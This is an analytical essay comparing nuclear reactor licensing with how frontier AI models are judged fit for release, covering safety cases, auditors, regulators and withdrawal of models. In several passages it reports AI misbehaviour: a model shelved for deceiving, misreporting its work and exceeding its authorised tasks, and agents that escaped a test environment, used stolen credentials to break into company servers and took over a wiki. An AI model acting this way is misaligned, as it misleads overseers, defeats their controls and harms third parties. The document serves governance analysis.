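Feakins and colleagues also found gaps in the reasoning of safety cases. In one published example, the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence, with no argument to connect the two. They warn of "paper safety", in which a safety case is used merely to approve a decision already made. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has also criticised safety cases, suggesting that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence instead. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence throughout development.

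Starting a safety case early is better, for the same reason that it was cheaper to add a back-up system to Hinkley Point C while the plant was still being designed. The comparison with aircraft is less convincing, because an aircraft designer can calculate what a thicker wing spar will do, whereas an AI developer who removes dangerous material from the training data has to test the finished model to find out what difference it made. A safety case that covers the model's whole life would therefore still depend heavily on tests.

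Bloomfield and Rushby require a theory that leads from what someone has measured ("4.6 million conversations produced no harmful answer") to the useful claim ("customers will rarely get a harmful answer"). Avionics has such theories for established kinds of test. Bloomfield and Rushby say the usual tests of AI models, including attempts by experts to provoke bad behaviour, give "very low confidence" because no comparable theory connects them with behaviour in use. In their version of a safety case, anyone can attach a written doubt to any step, for example that the model recognised the tests. The developer must then refute the doubt or openly accept the remaining risk. This rule adds little work and would suit AI safety cases well, since the doubts are easy to state even when nobody can yet resolve them.

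Some methods for judging people may also be relevant to AI models. *Assurance of Safety-Critical AI-Enabled Capabilities* (2026) compares three traditions and finds that some principles for human organisations apply to AI more directly than through software engineering. An air force, for example, trains, examines and supervises a pilot and makes someone responsible for the result, without inspecting the pilot's brain. The only support for the comparison comes from a workshop of practitioners. Exams also reveal less about models than about people. An examiner can infer a great deal about a person from a few dozen answers because people who pass hard questions rarely fail easy ones, whereas models that excel at mathematics still get some everyday questions wrong.

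### AI in nuclear plants

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software applies its existing rules to machine learning. It defines software to include all data that determine how a computer carries out its calculations, which covers a model's weights. Anyone who wanted a neural network to decide when to trip a reactor would therefore have to verify it against a specification after each phase and analyse the effect of every change. A very small network with proven properties might conceivably meet these rules, but a large language model could not, for the reasons already given, so the rules in effect exclude it from protection systems. Some standards in other industries explicitly forbid certain uses of machine learning.

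American nuclear plants use AI to handle documents, not to control the plant. AI tools were offered at nearly all of the country's 94 reactors in 2026 and accepted at most of them, according to an IEEE Spectrum article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). In August, the Californian company Atomic Canyon and industry groups launched the Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant, or NIVA, which helps staff search a plant's enormous collection of documents. In Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026), Atomic Canyon's chief executive said the industry could not expand without such tools because it lacks engineers. He also said the tools should help workers and never replace them.

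Designers of new reactors use AI in similar ways. Cowboy State Daily's *Is AI Safe Enough To Develop Nuclear Power?* (2026) reports that TerraPower, according to its founder Bill Gates, uses AI to check plans and designs for its Wyoming reactor and to help with permit paperwork. Jackson Harter of the Idaho National Laboratory estimated that AI gets a safety document 70% to 90% complete, and said that an expert then has to examine it and remains responsible for it. In a related project at the University of Wyoming, a language model will pass data between established simulation programs and catch common errors, but the researchers won't let it invent methods.

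404 Media's *Atoms for Algorithms* describes an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium where speakers, including a US Department of Energy official, imagined AI that designs, builds and even runs nuclear plants. Running a plant involves many jobs, and a model that schedules maintenance needs much less evidence of safety than one that can block an emergency reactor shutdown.

Using AI only for documents makes its mistakes easier to catch, but they can still cause harm. If an assistant retrieves an outdated procedure and a technician enters the wrong pressure limit from it, the trip computer will apply that limit. The task force's rule about laptops that load such limits suggests an independent check of the data, which can be as simple as a second person comparing the number with the approved original.

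## Who decides that an AI model is fit to release

Nuclear regulators' rules effectively keep large language models out of reactor protection systems, but no American regulator has to approve the same models before their developers release them to the public. The developer tests the model, compares the results with limits it wrote itself, publishes a report and decides whether to release the model. Outsiders have started to take part, mostly on terms the developer sets.

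### How OpenAI decides

OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two thresholds for a model's abilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and improving AI itself. A model that reaches the High threshold could make known routes to severe harm easier, so OpenAI must add safeguards before releasing it. A model that reaches the Critical threshold could open new routes, so OpenAI must also have safeguards in place during development.

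Staff first run automated tests that indicate whether a new model may have reached a threshold. They then add slower evidence, such as attempts by experts to misuse the model. According to OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which the company wrote to comply with Californian and EU law, deciding whether the model has reached the threshold is a "holistic judgment" to which outside experts "may" contribute. An internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, the company's leaders can approve or reject the group's advice, and a committee of the board oversees their decisions.

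Other developers have similar arrangements. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), Anthropic takes high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, and Google DeepMind takes them to internal councils. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compared three companies' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. All three companies set conditions for halting development, but they said only that they intended to explore outside oversight.

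OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, that Astra was its first model to reach the Critical threshold, which it did in cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra that month (Gangwar, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*, 2026). OpenAI itself had written the threshold, judged that the model had crossed it, and judged that the extra safeguards were good enough.

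A reactor licence divides these decisions between more people.

| Question | Reactor protection software | Frontier AI model in the United States |
|---|---|---|
| Who sets the acceptable risk? | The law and the regulator | The developer |
| Who has to prove something? | The operator has to show that the system is safe | The developer has to satisfy itself, and a government that objects needs legal grounds |
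| Who checks? | Independent verifiers and assessors, then the regulator | The developer's staff, and outsiders the developer invites |
| Who pays? | The operator, which can't choose its regulator | Usually the developer, which can choose its auditor |
| Who can stop it? | The regulator | The developer's leaders and, in unusual cases, the government |

### What counts as an acceptable risk

OpenAI treats a risk as severe if a model could contribute materially to more than 50 deaths, or more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. It releases a model only if the risk that remains after its safeguards is "acceptable", but it publishes no maximum acceptable probability for such an incident. Its risk tiers describe what a model can do, such as help a novice make a known biological weapon.

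Nuclear engineers proposed figures for acceptable risk decades ago. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (Khlaaf and Myers West, 2025) describes the work of Chauncey Starr, an engineer who helped found risk analysis. Starr suggested that nuclear power should never expose a person to more than a 10⁻⁴ chance of death per year, about the risk of everyday life, and proposed 10⁻⁸ as a design target. In a country of 340 million people, the upper limit would allow 34,000 deaths a year and the target about three. The two figures are far apart, but people can at least argue about where between them a technology should fall.

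If a country applied the stricter figure to AI, and everyone in it were equally exposed, the figure would allow an incident that killed 50 people about once every 15 years, or one that killed a million people about once every 290,000 years. Nobody could demonstrate that lower rate by testing, so a developer would have to argue for it from other evidence, as aircraft makers do.

Starr thought that technologists in a democracy should measure risks and leave others to decide how much risk to accept. Khlaaf and Myers West object that AI developers now do both. They are most concerned about defence, where developers cite a race with China as a reason to adopt AI quickly. They think AI models should have to meet the risk thresholds that already apply to military and safety-critical systems. They also reject average human performance as a standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable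 ways than people do.

Supporters of faster adoption can reply that soldiers may die while they wait for a useful system. Khlaaf and Myers West answer that the enemy can exploit an insecure model. Both harms are possible, and which matters more depends on the system.

The argument is stronger on who should decide whether a risk is acceptable than on what the limit should be. The American military standard MIL-STD-882E sets no maximum risk, so an army could adopt a language model under the existing rules if a senior official formally accepted the risk. Even that would be better than letting the supplier decide.

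### Who has to prove what

A nuclear regulator that can't tell whether software is safe refuses permission, as Canada's did at Darlington.

OpenAI applies a similar rule internally. When it can't rule out that a model has crossed a threshold, it has treated the model as if it had. *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, which OpenAI published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to write structured safety documents before they continue any frontier training run based on reinforcement learning (training by reward). This partly answers the complaint by Feakins and colleagues that AI safety cases start too late. OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and admits that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The larger difference from nuclear power is that a reactor operator has to convince someone outside its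 own organization that the reactor is safe.

A bill that Anthropic drafted and circulated in Congress would put the burden of proof on the government. According to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or of causing more than $1 billion in damage. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* adds that the Commerce Department would have to ask a federal judge in Washington to halt a model, and that no other agency could act on its own.

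Under a rule like Anthropic's, Darlington would probably have opened on time, because nobody could have shown a court that its software was about to cause a disaster. The rule would matter even more for AI, because tests of models are such weak evidence that usually nobody knows whether a model is dangerous. Anthropic's rule would allow the use of doubtful systems that a nuclear regulator would keep out of use.

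How sure anyone should be before delaying a model depends on what a mistake would cost. Suppose a delay costs D and prevents harm H if the model turns out to be dangerous, which has probability p. The delay is worthwhile if

p·H > D, or p > D/H

If a delay costs $1 billion and the possible harm is $100 billion, a 1% chance of that harm is enough to justify the delay. A court that required proof that harm was more likely than not would set the threshold above 50%. Requiring such proof would be reasonable for a model whose worst failures would cost no more than the delay.

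Anthropic's spokesperson replied that the bill would let the government "block or deter dangerous deployments" of the most powerful models. The company added that it would also require developers to test their models, disclose the findings and have them independently evaluated. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called Anthropic's bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival bill in the House of Representatives. The FRONTIER Act would authorize the government to halt dangerous models, according to The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?*.

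Anthropic also had recent experience of a government acting without a judge. In June 2026 the US government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks. Judicial review is a sensible protection against arbitrary orders, but it doesn't require the burden of proof that Anthropic chose. A law could let a company appeal to a judge and still make the company prove its case.

### Who checks, and who pays them

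In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" to the company. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, sets out the terms. Apollo will have six people at OpenAI for four months. They will check, for instance, whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, and whether OpenAI's monitors would notice. They can examine unreleased models, training data and behaviour that the monitors flagged.

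Apollo will publish two reports. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details, but not to remove a finding because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what it learned from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo may say so.

In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale said that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Even with these limits, the agreements let outsiders examine much more than the finished product. The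 right to report a refusal is particularly useful because it shows readers what evidence is missing.

Outside assessors also need employees who feel free to talk to them. On 9 October OpenAI confirmed that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during an investigation into how OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of the AI company Hugging Face in July. In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that the only reason the company gave was how he had communicated with METR, and that "talking to METR was my job". Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of talking too much to outside safety organisations. He denied leaking the company's intellectual property.

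OpenAI said that the three had broken clear policies on sensitive information. In the statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Parted Ways For 'Breach Of Trust'* (2026), it added that its investigation had found a breach of trust beyond what the researchers described, and that the decisions "were not about raising safety concerns". It also repeated its commitment to embedding outside assessors. OpenAI has not said what the further breach was, so outsiders can't judge who is right. Whoever is right, employees who don't know which conversation led to a colleague losing his job may well say less to the next assessor. The nuclear regulators' task force, by contrast, obliges developers to answer assessors' questions.

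The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump and the leaders of six companies signed on 29 September, also includes outside audits. ("Super intelligence" is the administration's name for AI.) Each company promised internal controls, a team to check that they work, an independent auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of its board. The Accord is voluntary. Trump called it morally binding and said that AI companies should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The Accord does not name a common auditor or a testing method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*.

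On 3 December the White House announced that companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and have minimum standards for their internal controls by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors may therefore start work a month before there is an agreed minimum to audit against, much as Darlington's developers started without an agreed standard.

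In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) make a more detailed proposal, defining four levels of assurance so that readers know how far to trust an audit. Level 1, which they recommend for all frontier AI, matches the best current practice and relies heavily on what the company tells the auditor. At level 2, which they recommend the most advanced developers reach soon, auditors see more private information, depend less on the company's word and examine the whole company, including its security and how it makes decisions. Levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible, but at level 4 auditors could rule out significant deception by the company.

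OpenAI's new agreements probably fall between levels 1 and 2. The assessors see a great deal of private material, but each examines only a few questions, and they still rely partly on OpenAI to confirm what employees say.

Brundage and colleagues also address the weakness that Ross Anderson found in the Common Criteria, where sellers looked for the laboratory that asked the fewest questions. They want auditors to disclose financial ties, work under standard contracts and wait before taking a job with a company they audited. A separate body, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of American listed companies, would audit the auditors and could withdraw their accreditation. Anthropic's draft bill would let developers pay evaluators as long as the payment didn't depend on the result. That helps, but an evaluator that hopes for next year's contract still has a reason to please the client.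 Reactor owners also pay fees that fund their regulator, but they can't switch to another one.

Some of the people behind the proposal work for METR, Apollo Research and Transluce, which would gain business from it. They also have more experience with such audits than almost anyone else, and the proposed safeguards would restrict auditors as well as developers.

### Who can stop a release

A developer can stop its own release. On 28 September, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that internal tests had found that the model was more deceptive than its predecessor and sometimes misreported what it had done. It also went beyond its authorised tasks without asking. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said that it "didn't quite meet the bar" on staying within its authorisation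 and on telling users what work it had done. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Cancels GPT-6.1 Astra Debut After Tests Flag Safety Concerns* reports that the model had improved in other ways, such as giving up less often on hard tasks.

This is good evidence that internal test results can change a launch date, but weaker evidence about the standard a model has to meet. Jain said that the model had done worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, but The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* notes that nobody said which ones. Outsiders can't tell how far the model fell short of the standard, or whether OpenAI's earlier releases would have met it.

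Neither California nor the EU requires a developer to get permission before releasing a model. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) has applied since January 2026. A large developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and a transparency report on each new frontier model by the time of its release. The Decoder's *Anthropic supports California's AI law*, written while the act was a bill, lists other duties, including reporting safety incidents within 15 days and protecting whistleblowers. Companies that break the rules face fines.

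The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. A developer that follows the accompanying Code of Practice also writes a safety framework and a report on each model. Under the Code, OpenAI has to update its report if it has good reason to think its grounds for accepting the risk have seriously weakened. The European Commission doesn't license models before release, but since August 2026 it has been able to require a developer to restrict or withdraw one.

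These laws make developers explain themselves, so critics and courts can hold them to what they have said, but developers still decide what risk is acceptable. A company could publish an honest report of a large risk and release the model the same day, although a European authority might then act against it.

The US government relies on voluntary review. In June 2026 President Trump ordered a scheme that lets the government examine frontier models before release, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026). *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) reported in August that the administration was not publishing its rules for such models. Developers that can't read the rules can't plan their evidence around them, and the public can't check whether officials apply them evenly.

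The US government used export controls to stop Anthropic's models in June. It can therefore act quickly when it wants to, but the law it used was meant for trade and doesn't set a limit on acceptable risk.

### Pressure on testing and release dates

The clearest sign of commercial pressure is the pace of releases. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna in September 2026 and planned GPT-6.1 Astra for October. At that rate, a four-month assessment like Apollo's can't finish before each launch.

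The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, from April 2025, mentions reports that OpenAI had greatly shortened its safety reviews since GPT-4. Johannes Heidecke, OpenAI's head of preparedness, replied that automation had helped the company strike "a good balance". That is plausible, because a computer can run in an hour tests that once took a team a week. But automation helps least with the unexpected problems that experts find by spending time with a model.

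In the same month, OpenAI said it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, as Fortune (2025) reported. It would do this only if the overall risk did not rise, according to the Decoder. A reactor operator can't ask for a weaker trip computer because a neighbouring plant has one. The clause has some logic for AI, because one developer's caution prevents less harm if an equally dangerous model is already available, but every developer can reason this way about the others.

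Most of the evidence that AI developers can resist commercial pressure comes from after the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it meant to release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. The company's new monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the work it monitors. According to Business Today's *OpenAI to tighten AI safety rules after AI agents hacked startup*, Amelia Glaese, a vice president at OpenAI, said that teams could not resume until they met the requirements, "as long as it takes". In September Altman and the heads of Anthropic and xAI called for slower development, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta argued against it.

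These delays cost OpenAI money. They also fit the stopping rule described earlier, because after a public scandal another failure would cost OpenAI much more, so it had a commercial reason to slow down as well as a moral one. A company's behaviour when nobody outside knows about a problem is a firmer test, and OpenAI's record on disclosure is mixed. The Standard's *OpenAI to regularly disclose AI misbehavior, warns safety challenges remain* (2026) reports that OpenAI acknowledged some incidents only after others had made them public. OpenAI knew that its agents had taken over a dormant German wiki but did not disclose it. The company said that this was not a security incident and resembled behaviour it had already reported. It has since begun to publish regular reports.

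### Objections to the nuclear comparison

*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Most concern weapons, treaties and international bodies. A smaller, newer group concerns domestic safety regulation, which resembles reactor licensing. Many people doubt that nuclear rules have anything to teach AI developers, but their objections don't apply equally to both groups.

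Critics point out that AI is general-purpose. A trip computer is licensed for one job, while people use the same AI model to write poems and to ask about allergies. Nobody can show that a model is safe for every use. A regulator could still require whoever offers a particular use, such as medical advice, to provide evidence that the model is safe for it. A review of the model itself could reasonably cover the few dangers that are present whatever its owner meant it for, such as skill at breaking into computers.

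AI also changes fast, so a licence that froze a model, as Darlington's first licence froze its software, would soon leave the model out of date. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate audit can become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest that audit findings should lapse automatically when the assumptions behind them no longer hold, and that automated checks should run continuously between deeper reviews. This seems workable, though it gives less assurance than examining one version that never changes.

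The third objection is that AI has many makers, most of them private, whereas governments controlled nuclear technology from the start. This is a serious problem for a worldwide agreement, because one country's licence doesn't bind a developer elsewhere. It is a weak argument against licensing at home, because many private firms make medicines and aircraft parts, and regulators approve those before sale.

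Hatz replies to the critics that an analogy can be useful even where the two fields differ, because it supplies concepts, leads people to consider bolder policies, and shows what won't work. One concept from the works she reviewed is "affirmative safety", which requires developers to show that they keep certain risks below preset limits. Her reply is fair, but it makes the analogy almost impossible to refute, since any difference between the fields becomes another lesson. Anyone who wants to apply a particular nuclear rule to AI still has to argue for that rule separately.

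### Whether a release can be undone

If developers can withdraw a model after release, they have a good reason to accept less proof beforehand than a reactor operator would. Their ability to withdraw it depends on how they release it.

A hosted model runs on the developer's computers and customers reach it over the internet, so the developer can release it in stages, watch how people use it and withdraw it. Anthropic cut off access to two models on 12 June 2026 and restored it on 1 July. Suppose a model gives one dangerous answer in a million conversations, and people have ten million conversations with it a day. If the developer takes three days to notice the problem and withdraw the model, about 30 people will have received a dangerous answer.

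Withdrawing a model doesn't undo the harm it may already have caused, such as a customer following its advice or an agent stealing data. Serious harm can also occur before release. The agents that broke into Hugging Face had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials, according to Global News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). A licence that applied only at release would not have covered them. OpenAI now requires a safety review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before public release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). It also keeps frontier models off the live internet during training.

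Anyone can copy the weights of a downloadable model. The developer can take down the original file, but not the copies. In the example above, ten more people would get a dangerous answer every day for as long as people kept using the copies at the same rate. The developer can't force anyone to install a correction, and users can retrain the model to remove its safeguards. A court order against the developer wouldn't remove the copies either. Hatz notes that releasing weights has no direct parallel in nuclear technology. Someone could also steal a hosted model's weights and make them downloadable, so whether a hosted release is reversible also depends on how well the developer guards the weights.

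Downloadable models are easier to check in one respect, because any researcher can test them without the developer's permission. The results also stay valid for that version, since the developer can't quietly change it. But if the researcher finds something dangerous, it is too late to withdraw the model. According to Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks*, OpenAI has said that international discussions of standards need to cover both open and closed models. OpenAI sells hosted models and might gain from rules that slowed down free competitors. Even so, downloadable models should not be exempt, and the case for demanding strong evidence before release is better for them than for hosted ones.

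A developer could reduce the risk by hosting a model for several months before publishing its weights. Customers would expose the common failures while the developer could still withdraw the model. Their use would not show what the model can do without its safeguards, so testers would have to remove the safeguards and test the model before the weights are published.
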